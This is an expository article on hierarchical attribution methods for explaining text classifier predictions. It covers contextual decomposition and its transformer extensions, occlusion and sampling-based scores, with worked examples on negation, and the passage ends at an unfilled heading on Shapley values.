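# Hierarchical attribution for text classifiers: scoring word groups, building the tree, and the assumptions behind both

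## What a tree of scored word groups shows

Hierarchical attribution methods explain individual predictions of a text classifier. They arrange the words of the input into nested groups, from single words up to the whole text, and score each group by its effect on the output. The result is a tree that a person can read from the bottom up. Work on these methods began in 2018. Researchers have tested them mostly on sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. In these reviews, a word like "not" can reverse the sentiment of a whole sentence.

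### The output and its margin

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network the last steps are nearly always the same. The network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits $g_1, \dots, g_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

With two classes, positive and negative, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, called the margin, $m = g_{\text{pos}} - g_{\text{neg}}$. The probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so margins of 0, 3.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 50%, 95% and 27%. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, used the same difference to reduce two class scores to one, and observed that it was essentially the same as either score alone, up to a factor of two. With more than two classes,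 the margin can be the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, as in HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*.

An attribution score measures how much a word or word group pushed the model towards or away from a class. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, defines attribution as estimating the contribution of input features. The library lets the user choose which class to explain. Here, a word group is any set of words in the input, and a span is a word group whose words are adjacent.

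### Why one score per word hides negation

Most attribution methods score single words. This is not enough when a word's effect depends on its neighbours, and negation is the plainest example. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, illustrate their method with the phrase "not very good", which a classifier should classify as negative even though "very good" is positive.

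The numbers below are invented for that phrase. The function $v$ gives the positive score minus the negative score when only the listed words are present.

| Words present | $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| very | 0.2 |
| good | 2.0 |
| not, very | −0.6 |
| very, good | 3.0 |
| not, good | −1.5 |
| not, very, good | −1.0 |

The full phrase has a margin of −1.0, so the prediction is negative. Scoring each word by the margin it has alone doesn't explain this prediction. Those margins are −0.5, 0.2 and 2.0, which add up to 1.7 and would make the phrase 85% positive.

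Another choice is to delete each word in turn and record how much the margin changes. Without "good" the margin goes from −1.0 to −0.6, so "good" gets a score of −0.4, even though it is the most favourable word in the phrase. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, show the same effect with "not interesting", where removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative and so the word gets a negative score. The scores 2.0 and −0.4 are both valid, since 2.0 is the effect of "good" on its own and −0.4 is its effect next to "not very". A display that gives each word only one score can't show that the effect changed.

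A more careful method, Shapley values from game theory, divides the total of −1.0 among the three words by averaging each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. The scores then sum to the prediction. But the method is additive, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its words' scores, and no additive method can reproduce the table. To match the single-word rows, it would have to score "not" at −0.5 and "good" at 2.0. "Not good" would then score 1.5, but its margin is −1.5. The difference of 3.0 is an interaction, the part of two groups' joint effect that the sum of their separate effects leaves out.

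Real classifiers show the same difficulty. Murdoch and colleagues examined a negative fragment of a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite". In a simple word-counting model, "favorite" is strongly positive, with a weight in the 93rd percentile. They report that existing word-scoring methods, applied to their network, rated the word neutral or highly negative. Their own method, which can score whole phrases, rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. They chose this example to motivate the method, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

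### From a million groups to 39

If single words are not enough, scoring every group is practical only for short texts. Three words form seven non-empty groups, but 20 words form $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$. Keeping only spans, or groups of consecutive words, leaves $20 \times 21 / 2 = 210$, which is still far too many to show a reader. A binary tree over the same 20 words has 39 nodes, made up of the 20 words and the 19 joins that combine them.

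Singh and colleagues argue that earlier methods could score a group of words but offered no way to search the possible groups for a small set worth showing. They cite work in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people prefer explanations that are simple but informative, and they propose the tree as a compromise between the two.

For "not very good", a useful tree has −0.5 for "not", 0.2 for "very" and 2.0 for "good" at the bottom, then "very good" at 3.0, then the whole phrase at −1.0. It shows that "very" strengthens "good" and "not" reverses the result. But three words allow three different binary trees. Joining "not" and "very" first gives a middle node of −0.6, so adding "good" appears to make a mildly negative phrase more negative, which is hard to make sense of. Joining "not" and "good" first gives −1.5, which "very" then softens to −1.0. The scores in all three trees come from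 the same table, but the trees give rather different accounts of the prediction.

This saving requires a person or an algorithm to choose the tree. With 20 words, there are 1,767,263,190 possible binary trees even if every group must be a span. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) regard the choice of groups as the key point of hierarchical attribution, because each group's score is calculated separately and doesn't depend on the tree.

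Chen and colleagues compare three explanations of a negative prediction for the review "a waste of good performance". LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, picks out "waste". The phrase-scoring method of Murdoch and colleagues picks out "waste of". The HEDGE tree shows the positive word "good" and the larger groups in which other words outweigh it. Its highest-scoring span is "waste of good".

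The span "waste of good" is not a grammatical phrase. Its presence in the tree might be a flaw in the explanation, or it might accurately reflect a classifier that doesn't group words the way people do. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect. An odd-looking span makes the explanation less plausible, but it is weak evidence for or against faithfulness, and studying the tree further won't settle the question.

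### What every method has to choose

Every method must specify which output it explains, how it scores a group, and which groups it joins or splits. The choice of output changes the resulting scores. Murdoch and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues use logits. HEDGE scores a span by the gap between the predicted class and the highest-scoring other class, but measures interactions on the probability of the predicted class. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses that probability.

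The scale affects how strong a word looks. In the invented example, adding "very" to "good" raises the margin from 2.0 to 3.0 and the probability of the positive class from 88% to 95%, a gain of seven percentage points. The same rise of 1.0 in the margin, starting from an even split, would add 23 percentage points. On the probability scale, a word looks weaker just because the classifier was already confident. The sign of a score can also differ between methods. The predicted class for "not very good" is negative, so a method that measures support for the predicted class would give "good" a score of −2.0 where the table has 2.0.

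How to score a group matters even more. The table of $v$ assumes that the model receives only the group. One could instead remove the group from the full text and record the change in score. For "very good", the first approach gives 3.0. The second compares the full phrase, at −1.0, with "not" alone, at −0.5, and gives −0.5. So the same group in the same model can be strongly positive or mildly negative, depending on how one defines its effect. Both approaches also require a choice of what replaces the missing words, which could be nothing, a padding token (a meaningless filler symbol) or a word sampled from elsewhere. A third approach removes no words and splits the network's internal activations into a part due to the group and a remainder.

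An agglomerative method builds the tree by joining single words into larger and larger groups, while a divisive method starts from the whole text and splits it. Most methods also follow a contiguity rule, which allows only adjacent groups to be joined. In "not very good", this rules out a tree that pairs "not" with "good", because "very" stands between them. Ju and colleagues call this the connecting rule and drop it, arguing that it follows human reading habits and has no counterpart in a transformer, a type of network that relates all the words of a text to each other in parallel.

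### The methods and their common test set

The table lists the main methods in order. The last column has three types of classifier: the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time; the CNN, which processes short windows of words; and BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of general text before it is trained on the task. The table gives both years when a preprint came out before the year that later papers cite.

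| Method | Year | Source | How the groups arise | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition (CD) | 2018 | Murdoch and colleagues | Scores any given phrase; builds no tree | LSTM |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) | 2019 (preprint 2018) | Singh and colleagues | Grows spans from single words | LSTM |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD); sampling and occlusion (SOC) | 2020 (preprint 2019) | Jin and colleagues | Work upwards from words to phrases | LSTM, BERT |
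| HEDGE | 2020 | Chen and colleagues | Splits spans from the whole text down | LSTM, CNN, BERT |
| HE | 2023 (preprint 2022) | Ju and colleagues | Joins any two groups, adjacent or not | BERT |
| Poincaré Explanation (PE) | 2024 | Chen and colleagues | Joins groups, adjacent or not, using distances in a curved space | BERT |

Most of these methods are tested on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Richard Socher and colleagues published in 2013. It consists of movie reviews between 2 and 52 words long. The version with two labels, positive and negative, is called SST-2. In their HEDGE experiments, Chen and colleagues report that it has 6,920 training examples, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Their LSTM classified 84% of the examples correctly and their BERT model 92%.

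The dataset is useful for this work because people labelled the sentiment of each whole review and of every phrase in its parse tree, a grammatical breakdown into nested phrases. Researchers can therefore compare a method's score for "very good" with a human judgement of the same phrase. This comparison checks only whether the score is plausible to people, since a phrase's effect on the classifier may differ from how people judge it.

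The evidence is also narrow because the papers share a test bed. Sorting short opinions about films into two classes is close to the most favourable setting for a method that explains negation. Several of the papers also use other tasks or datasets. Ju and colleagues add a task in which the classifier must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the main comparison in the PE experiments uses two review datasets and the six-class TREC instead of SST-2. Still, no model in the table is larger than BERT, which is small by present standards.

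### Where the family stands now

By 2021 hierarchical explanation was established enough to have its own section in a review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The section covers the methods from CD to HEDGE. Much of the work since then keeps one part of the original programme and drops another.

One branch of this work still splits activations but largely no longer builds phrase trees. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends the technique to transformers under the name CD-T and uses it to find circuits, sets of internal components responsible for a behaviour. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes how CD-T was applied to a BERT model that assigns cancer scores to pathology reports. The method isolates a stable circuit and then lists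 the words to which that circuit attends most. Urologists who reviewed the output found that it highlighted diagnostically relevant criteria, though the paper questions the rigour of that review.

Other methods keep the nested groups but fix them before scoring. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) divides a long input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words and scores them from coarse to fine. Its method, MExGen, explains generated text instead of a class label. *SCAR* (2025) uses a grammatical parse to divide up the score that a reward model, which is trained to rate answers, gives to a text. It relies on Owen values, which extend Shapley values to players in preset groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies a multi-level form of Owen values to images. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users adjust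 the groups. Participants in its study rated the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods, including MExGen.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) evaluates explanations built from three attribution methods on four properties and finds that none is consistently best. It too uses small models, BERT-base and BART-base, and leaves out larger ones for lack of computing resources.

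Interactions can now be found among large numbers of input features, at least when only a few of the interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) searches for them among more than 1,000 features without building a tree. It returns a list of interacting groups, which the paper acknowledges can be slow to go through by hand.

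## Scoring a group by splitting the network's activations

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores a word group without removing any words from the text. It divides every activation (each number that one layer passes to the next) into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that holds everything else. The group's attribution score is the β part of the logit. Murdoch and colleagues worked out the rules for this split in LSTMs, and later papers extended them to other networks.

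### Carrying two parts through the network

The split is easy at the input. A network represents each word as a vector, and the vectors of the group's words go to β while all the others go to γ. From there on, each layer needs a rule that turns the pair it receives into a new pair, and the new pair has to add up to the layer's true output. If $h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T$ is the last state of the network and $W$ holds the weights of the output layer, the logits are

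$$W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$$

and the first term is the group's score. Take "very good" as the group in "not very good", where the margin is −1.0. If the rules give "very good" a score of 3.0, they must give −4.0 to the rest, which covers "not" and also whatever "not" does to the other two words.

This sum is exact under any rule, because whatever amount the rule assigns to the group, the remainder counts as γ. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the scores are faithful. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, use the term descriptive accuracy for how well an interpretation approximates what the model has learned. They suggest testing it on simulated data, where the researcher knows which relationships a well-trained model should have learned. Justifying one rule over another requires tests like that or an argument about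 what a score should mean.

We can multiply each part by a weight matrix separately, since $W(\beta+\gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. Constants, nonlinear activation functions and products of two activations are harder to split, and an LSTM has all three.

### The rules for an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a running memory, the cell state $c_t$, and updates it at each word:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

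Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $g_t$ is the new content from the current word. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old memory the network keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much it passes on. To compute a gate, the network adds a term from the current word, a term from its previous state and a learned constant called the bias, then applies an activation function to the sum.

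CD first has to divide the result of the activation function among those terms. Since $\tanh(a+b)$ is not $\tanh(a)+\tanh(b)$, the amount that $a$ adds depends on whether $b$ is already there. The method adds the terms in every possible order, records how much each one changes the result, and takes the average. This is the idea behind Shapley values again, but applied inside a single neuron to at most four terms, so it is cheap. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when the bias always came first. With a part β from the group, a part γ from the context and a bias ζ, the rule for an activation function σ is then

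$$\beta' = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+\zeta)-\sigma(\gamma+\zeta)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\zeta)-\sigma(\zeta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the group's effect with the context present, and the second is its effect with the context absent.

CD then splits the products. Suppose a gate has the value 0.8, of which 0.4 comes from the group, 0.3 from the context and 0.1 from the bias. It multiplies a content value of 0.5, made up of 0.6 from the group, −0.3 from the context and 0.2 from the bias. Multiplying out these parts gives nine terms that add up to 0.40. CD gives the group the three terms that involve the group alone or the group and a bias, which add up to 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.38. The other six add up to 0.02 and go to γ. Two of them, −0.12 and 0.18, multiply a group part by a context part, so they are interactions between the group and its context.

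Assigning the interactions to γ is a convention, and others are defensible. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on CD to measure how much words depend on each other, treats this choice as a source of error separate from the approximation in the activation functions. The convention seems sensible for negation because it is meant to keep the reversal caused by "not" out of the score of "good", so that a reader can see "good" as favourable and find the reversal higher up the tree.

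Murdoch and colleagues don't split the output gate $o_t$, because splitting it didn't improve their results. The group's part therefore passes through a gate that also depends on the context, so the context can shrink the group's score.

To test the method, they searched Yelp reviews for strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a part with strongly opposite sentiment, like "favorite" in "used to be my favorite". They used a simple regression model on words and short phrases to determine which sentiments were strong. CD gave the positive and negative parts clearly separate distributions of scores, while the two distributions were nearly identical under the four comparison methods. This is better evidence than the single example, but it only shows that CD scores agree with those of a simpler model. An LSTM could in principle treat a phrase differently from that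 model, in which case a faithful explanation of the LSTM would also differ from it.

### The rules for other networks

Singh and colleagues needed group scores for image classifiers as well as LSTMs, so they restated CD as one rule per type of layer. These are the scoring rules of ACD, whose tree-building step is a separate matter. For a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, each part gets a share of the bias in proportion to its size:

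$$\beta' = u + \frac{|u|}{|u|+|r|}\,b, \qquad \text{where } u = W\beta \text{ and } r = W\gamma$$

and γ gets the corresponding share. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several activations. The rule looks up which activation wins in the full text and takes that activation's β and γ. A ReLU, the activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, gives the group what it would produce by itself:

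$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

Scoring one group takes about as much computation as classifying the text once.

Singh and colleagues changed the 2018 rules because extending them directly to deep image networks produced noisy heat maps and gave enormous scores to some regions that should have been irrelevant. Their evidence for the new rules is a visual comparison of such heat maps. They report that the changes had no large effect on their small sentiment model, but Jin and colleagues later found that, for an SST-2 LSTM, CD's word scores agreed with a linear model's much better than ACD's did.

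The two rules give different results for a ReLU unit that receives 2 from the group, 1 from the bias and −3 from the context. These sum to 0, so the unit outputs 0. Under the 2018 rule, the group's effect is ReLU(0) − ReLU(−2) = 0 with the context present and ReLU(3) − ReLU(1) = 2 with it absent, so the group's contribution is the average, 1. Under ACD's rule, the group gets 2/(2+3) of the bias, or 0.4, so its contribution is ReLU(2 + 0.4) = 2.4.

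If the surrounding words change so that the context contributes −1, the total is 2 and the unit outputs 2. Under the 2018 rule, the group has an effect of 2 both with and without the context, so its score is 2. ACD's rule gives the group 2/(2+1) of the bias and a score of about 2.67. Both scores differ from those in the previous case, although the group is the same.

In the first case, ACD's rule passes on 2.4 for the group and −2.4 for everything else, even though the unit outputs zero for this text. The two parts cancel in the total, but only the 2.4 counts towards the group's score.

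### Two requirements for a group score

Jin and colleagues proposed two requirements that a scoring method has to satisfy before a tree of its scores can show how phrases combine. Let $\phi(p, x)$ be the score of a phrase $p$ in a text $x$.

The first requirement is non-additivity, meaning that $\phi(p,x)$ should not be the sum of the scores of the words in $p$. This is too strong if taken literally, because the score of a one-word phrase always equals that sum, and the scores of words that don't interact should add up. The requirement makes sense if it only means that the method must not force the phrase score to equal the sum. CD and ACD both meet this weaker requirement.

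The second is context independence. A phrase $p$ should have the same score in any two texts $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain it, so $\phi(p,x) = \phi(p,\tilde{x})$. Jin and colleagues base this on the interaction between two groups, a concept they take from game theory. Measuring what "very" and "good" gain by combining requires a score for "good" that doesn't already include the influence of "very". In a tree built from the bottom up, a phrase eventually combines with all the other words in the text, so Jin and colleagues ask that its score not depend on any of them.

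The argument works for the partner phrase, but the extra step needs its own justification, because one could also measure what combining "very" and "good" adds while "not" stays in place.

CD and ACD fail the second requirement because their scores depend on γ, which comes from the particular text. In the 2018 rule, γ appears in the formula for β′, and in ACD's rule, it appears in the denominator of the bias share. This proves that the context influences the score, but not by how much. In the ReLU example above, changing the context doubles the score under the 2018 rule but raises it by only about 11% under ACD's. Without a bias, ACD's rules for linear layers and ReLUs wouldn't depend on the context at all. Its max-pooling rule still would, since the context affects which activation is selected.

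### Averaging over other contexts

To meet the second requirement, Jin and colleagues average the context out. They define the N-context independent importance of a phrase as the change in the model's score when one masks the phrase, averaged over possible replacements for the N words around it:

$$\phi(p,\hat{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta}\backslash p;\hat{x}_\delta)\big]$$

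In this formula, $s$ is the model's score, $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the neighbouring words, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a sampled replacement for them, and $\backslash p$ means that the phrase is masked. For "very" in "not very good" with N = 1, the method would replace "not" and "good" with other words and record how much "very" matters each time. When N equals the length of the text, none of the original context remains, so the score depends only on the phrase, the model and the source of the replacements.

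Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies this idea inside the network, at each activation function. If $h$ is the full input to the function, the group's part of the output is

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h-\beta)\big]$$

where the average runs over the values that $h$ takes in the sampled contexts. Subtracting β from $h$ plays the role of masking the phrase. A companion method, SOC, masks the phrase in the text itself.

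Jin and colleagues train a small language model on the classifier's training texts and use it to propose the neighbouring words, because most longer phrases occur too rarely to rely on real occurrences. In their main experiments, they draw 20 samples of the 10 words next to the phrase. They run the classifier on every sample and store the input to each activation function for use in the average.

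Suppose the two contexts are equally likely in the ReLU unit. With a context of −3, $h$ is 0 and the difference is ReLU(0) − ReLU(−2) = 0. With a context of −1, $h$ is 2 and the difference is ReLU(2) − ReLU(0) = 2. SCD averages the two differences, which gives 1 in both texts.

| | Context −3 | Context −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the unit | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in output without the group's part | 0 | 2 |
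| Group's score, 2018 rule | 1 | 2 |
| Group's score, ACD's rule | 2.4 | 2.67 |
| Group's score, SCD | 1 | 1 |

That SCD and the 2018 rule agree in the first column is an accident of the numbers.

SCD also treats products in an LSTM differently. It gives the group the average difference between the full product and the product of the two context parts, so the interaction terms now go to the group. In the earlier gate example, counting the biases as context, the group would get 0.44 in that one context instead of 0.38, and the extra 0.06 is the sum of the two interaction terms. Averaging is meant to remove what is peculiar to one text, but a typical interaction with typical neighbours stays in the score.

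The independence is only approximate, because in a long review many words lie outside the sampled region and keep their influence. Jin and colleagues found that their results stopped improving once N was fairly large, which fits their assumption that distant words rarely interact. This assumption is plausible for short reviews but would be harder to defend for a text whose last sentence reverses everything before it.

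### One prediction or the model's average behaviour

Context-independent scores ignore the text around a word group, even though the tree is supposed to explain one prediction about that text. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes hierarchical explanation a global explanation problem. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local one describes what it did with a particular input. They argue that global scores can still explain an individual prediction once a hierarchy organises them.

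A group's score can reasonably average over the surrounding context, because each join in the tree brings more of that context into the group. "Good" can have the same favourable score in every review, and the reader sees the effect of "not" at the node where it joins. At the top, the group is the whole text, so no context is left to average over. If the score of "good" already included the effect of "not", the tree would show that effect twice or in the wrong place.

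In the ReLU example, the group has no effect on the unit in the first text and an effect of 2 in the second. Its SCD score is the average, 1, which matches neither text. When a group's effect varies a lot between contexts, as it does with negation, the average can be a poor description of all of them. The average also depends on which contexts the language model generates. With the same classifier and input, "cold" could get a different score from a language model trained on restaurant reviews than from one trained on weather reports.

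The published evidence doesn't settle the matter. Jin and colleagues report that SCD agrees better than CD with human phrase labels and, in most of their tests, with the word weights of a linear model. But the linear model gives each word the same weight in every text, so comparing scores with those weights favours context-independent scores and tells us little about whether a score describes a particular prediction.

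The two kinds of score seem best suited to different questions. A context-independent score is useful for learning how the model usually treats a phrase and what happened when particular phrases were combined. Someone asking which words the classifier relied on in one disputed decision needs the words' effect in that text, and an average over invented surrounding words may mislead them.

### Attention and layer normalisation

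Transformers make the splitting harder. In an attention layer, each position in the text computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The layer compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, turns the results into weights with softmax, and adds up the values with those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

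where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. If every query, key and value has a part from the group and a part from the context, the comparison between query and key already contains interactions. Softmax then makes each weight depend on all the others, and the weights multiply values that are themselves mixtures. A large part of what the layer does is interaction, so a convention about who gets the interactions matters more here than in an LSTM.

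Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations at each position and divides by their standard deviation, which gives them a standard spread. The mean can be split exactly between the group and its context, but the standard deviation can't, so the context affects how the group's part is scaled. Suppose the group's part is (2, −2). If the context's part is (−1, 1), the total is (1, −1), its standard deviation is 1, and the group's part stays at (2, −2). If the context's part is (2, −2), the total is (4, −4), its standard deviation is 4, and the group's part shrinks by a factor of four to (0.5, −0.5).

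Jin and colleagues work around both problems. SCD doesn't split softmax, and for phrases below a certain length it doesn't split the layer normalisation divisor either, because they assume a short phrase hardly affects it. They observed better results this way. But if the attention weights and the divisor come from the actual text, the score still depends on the context, so SCD's context independence is weaker for BERT than the definition suggests.

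Recent work on related splits has the same problem. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) separates a token's content from its position, and notes that the standard deviation still depends on both, so the split is approximate even in the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds that its approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to different positions in the six first-layer heads it analyses. This error is small, but it was measured in only one layer and for a split between position and content. Errors for word groups could build up over BERT's 12 layers.

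Methods that work backwards from the output also have to handle these layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes AttnLRP, which passes a share of the output score back through the network layer by layer. It needs modified rules for products, normalisation and activation functions, but not for linear layers.

### Contextual decomposition for transformers

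CD-T, the extension of CD to transformers, has two versions, which treat attention differently. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues present the first in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (2024). It keeps the attention weights whole and splits only the values, so the group's part of the output is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\beta^v_j$. They say the weights can also be split, but that the simpler rule was easier to implement and gave reliable results. They report that, in tests on BERT models for movie reviews and news topics, this version reliably finds words and phrases of contrasting sentiment or topic.

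The final version, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, splits the weights as well. It divides queries, keys and values by ACD's proportional rule, and then computes the group's attention from the group's parts alone:

$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta_k^\top \beta_q/\sqrt{d}\big), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\,\beta_v$$

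Everything else goes to γ.

The difference can be large. Suppose an attention head in the first layer processes the three words of "not very good", and the group is "good". At the position of "not", the head puts 90% of its weight on "good", where the group's part of the value is 2. In the first version, the group's contribution is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In the final version, the query at "not" contains nothing from the group, so the group's attention scores there are all zero, and softmax gives each word a weight of 1/3. The group's contribution is then 1/3 × 2, or about 0.67, and the remaining 1.13 goes to γ.

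The first rule is closer to what the network did with this text, while the final rule is closer to context independence, because the other words' queries and keys affect the group's weights only through how biases are shared. Neither rule is wrong in itself, but anyone comparing "CD-T scores" from two papers needs to know which rule produced them. The final paper's experiments are about circuits, so they don't show which rule scores words better.

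The final paper on CD-T treats self-attention as the only part of a transformer that still lacked a rule, and its equations include no rule for layer normalisation. It also describes a fix for numerical instability. Where the group's part and the rest have opposite signs in the same entry, the method sets one to zero and the other to their sum. A pair of 2.4 and −2.4, as in the ReLU example, would become 0 and 0. The total is still right, but we would expect opposite signs when the context works against a word, so the fix may remove some evidence of negation.

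CD-T's main change is that the group, and so the β part, can start from any internal component, such as the output of one attention head, instead of from words. For a head, β is usually the difference between its activation on this input and its average activation, and γ is the average. The method then measures how much of β reaches a later component. On three standard tasks, with GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, it achieved an average ROC AUC of 97% in recovering the attention heads that other researchers had identified by hand, where 50% would be chance. It took seconds, while an earlier automatic method often took hours. This is good evidence that splitting activations can trace influence through a transformer, but only indirect evidence about word groups, partly because the measure used between internal components does not distinguish positive from negative influence.

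Other methods hold values fixed in the layers that are hard to split. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer with ReLU activations as a linear model on a single input. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) holds the attention weights, normalisation divisors and neuron outputs at their values for the actual text. Each part then passes through attention separately. A softmax divides each neuron's output among the parts, giving most of it to the part that best matches the neuron's input weights. *DePass* was run on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, much larger than the BERT models in the earlier papers.

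For the ReLU unit, with the bias left out of the shares, this rule gives the group a score of 0 when the context is −3, because the unit outputs 0. When the context is −1, the group gets about 1.9 of the output of 2. Unlike SCD's scores, these reflect the unit's actual output in each text.

In its word-level form, DePass splits each activation into one part per token (a word or piece of a word), and the parts add up to the logit. Adding up the parts for a phrase gives an additive score, which can't represent "not good" any better than other additive scores can. One could instead run the method with two parts, the phrase and the rest of the text, and the softmax shares would then generally give a different result from the sum. Hong and colleagues test their output attributions on single tokens, so it remains open whether phrase scores obtained this way would be any good.

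## Scoring a group by changing the input text

Contextual decomposition needs access to the network's internals and a rule for every type of layer. One can also score a word group by changing the text, running the classifier again and comparing the outputs. This works with any classifier that returns its scores. The result depends on which texts one compares and on what replaces the missing words.

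### Removing the group or keeping only the group

Occlusion removes the group $p$ from the text $x$ and records how much the model's output $s$ falls:

$$\phi_{\text{occ}}(p,x) = s(x) - s(x\backslash p)$$

For a single word, researchers often call this leave-one-out. The isolated score does the opposite and keeps only the group:

$$\phi_{\text{iso}}(p) = s(p)$$

Jin and colleagues use the isolated score as a baseline under the name Direct Feed. In HEDGE, Chen and colleagues use a version that subtracts the strongest competing class:

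$$\psi(p) = f_{\hat y}(p) - \max_{y' \neq \hat y} f_{y'}(p)$$

Here $f_y$ is the model's output for class $y$, and $\hat y$ is the class it predicts for the whole text. With two classes, this is the margin, with its sign reversed if the model predicts the negative class.

Occlusion measures how much the prediction changes when the group is removed from the text, while the isolated score is the model's prediction from the group alone. In the running example "not very good", the group "very good" scores 3.0 in isolation and −0.5 by occlusion. The gap is the same for "not", which scores −0.5 in isolation and −4.0 by occlusion.

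Neither kind of score splits the prediction among the words. The three words' occlusion scores add up to −3.9, although the margin is only −1.0, because the scores for "not" and "good" each include the full interaction of −3.0 between them. The isolated scores, which total 1.7, leave out that interaction.

Occlusion can also underestimate the importance of redundant words. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", and the model's margin is 3.0 whether one or both words are present. Removing either word alone leaves the margin unchanged, so both get a score of 0, even though the prediction depends entirely on them. The isolated score is 3.0 for each.

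The isolated score has a different weakness because it includes the model's default leaning. If every margin in the table for "not very good" were 0.5 higher, including the margin for an empty text, "not" alone would score 0 instead of −0.5. The occlusion scores would stay the same because they are differences between margins.

Jin and colleagues compared Direct Feed's word scores with the weights of a linear model trained on SST-2 and found a correlation of 0.68 for an LSTM but only 0.20 for BERT. The result for BERT is surprisingly poor, since this test favours scores that ignore context. Occlusion, which keeps most of the sentence, did hardly better for BERT, at 0.22. This counts against one possible explanation, that BERT needs something like a full sentence to behave normally.

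### Averaging over sampled neighbours

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) samples the neighbouring words from a language model, as SCD does, but then applies occlusion to each version of the text and averages the differences:

$$\phi_{\text{SOC}}(p,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\hat x_\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \big[s(x_{-\delta};\hat x_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta,p\}};\hat x_\delta;0_p)\big]$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sampled neighbours $\hat x_\delta$, and $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without its original neighbouring words. The formula gives the N-context independent importance, using padding tokens $0_p$ to mask the group. With the same settings as for SCD (20 samples of 10 neighbouring words), each group takes 40 runs of the classifier, and a tree with 39 nodes takes about 1,500.

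The table of $v$ shows "good" in four contexts. Adding "good" changes the margin by 2.0 when nothing else is present, by −1.0 next to "not", by 2.8 next to "very" and by −0.4 next to both. The unweighted average of these changes is 0.85. This calculation is a simplified version of SOC, which samples new neighbours instead of including or removing the real ones.

SOC would also sample some neighbouring words more often than others. If "not" appeared in one context out of ten and "very" in half of them, the average for "good" would rise from 0.85 to 2.09. So a word looks favourable partly because writers seldom negate it. SOC measures how much a phrase usually matters to this classifier in the kind of text the language model has learned to produce.

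In a test with BERT on SST-2, Jin and colleagues found that padding the neighbours worked much worse than sampling them. One possible reason is that, in the formula, replacing the whole context with padding leaves only one context to average over. The score is then the isolated score minus the output for a text made entirely of padding.

Sampling only the nearby words does not solve the repetition problem when the other evidence lies further away. For this reason, Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the occlusion step with Shapley values in longer texts.

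### The Shapley value

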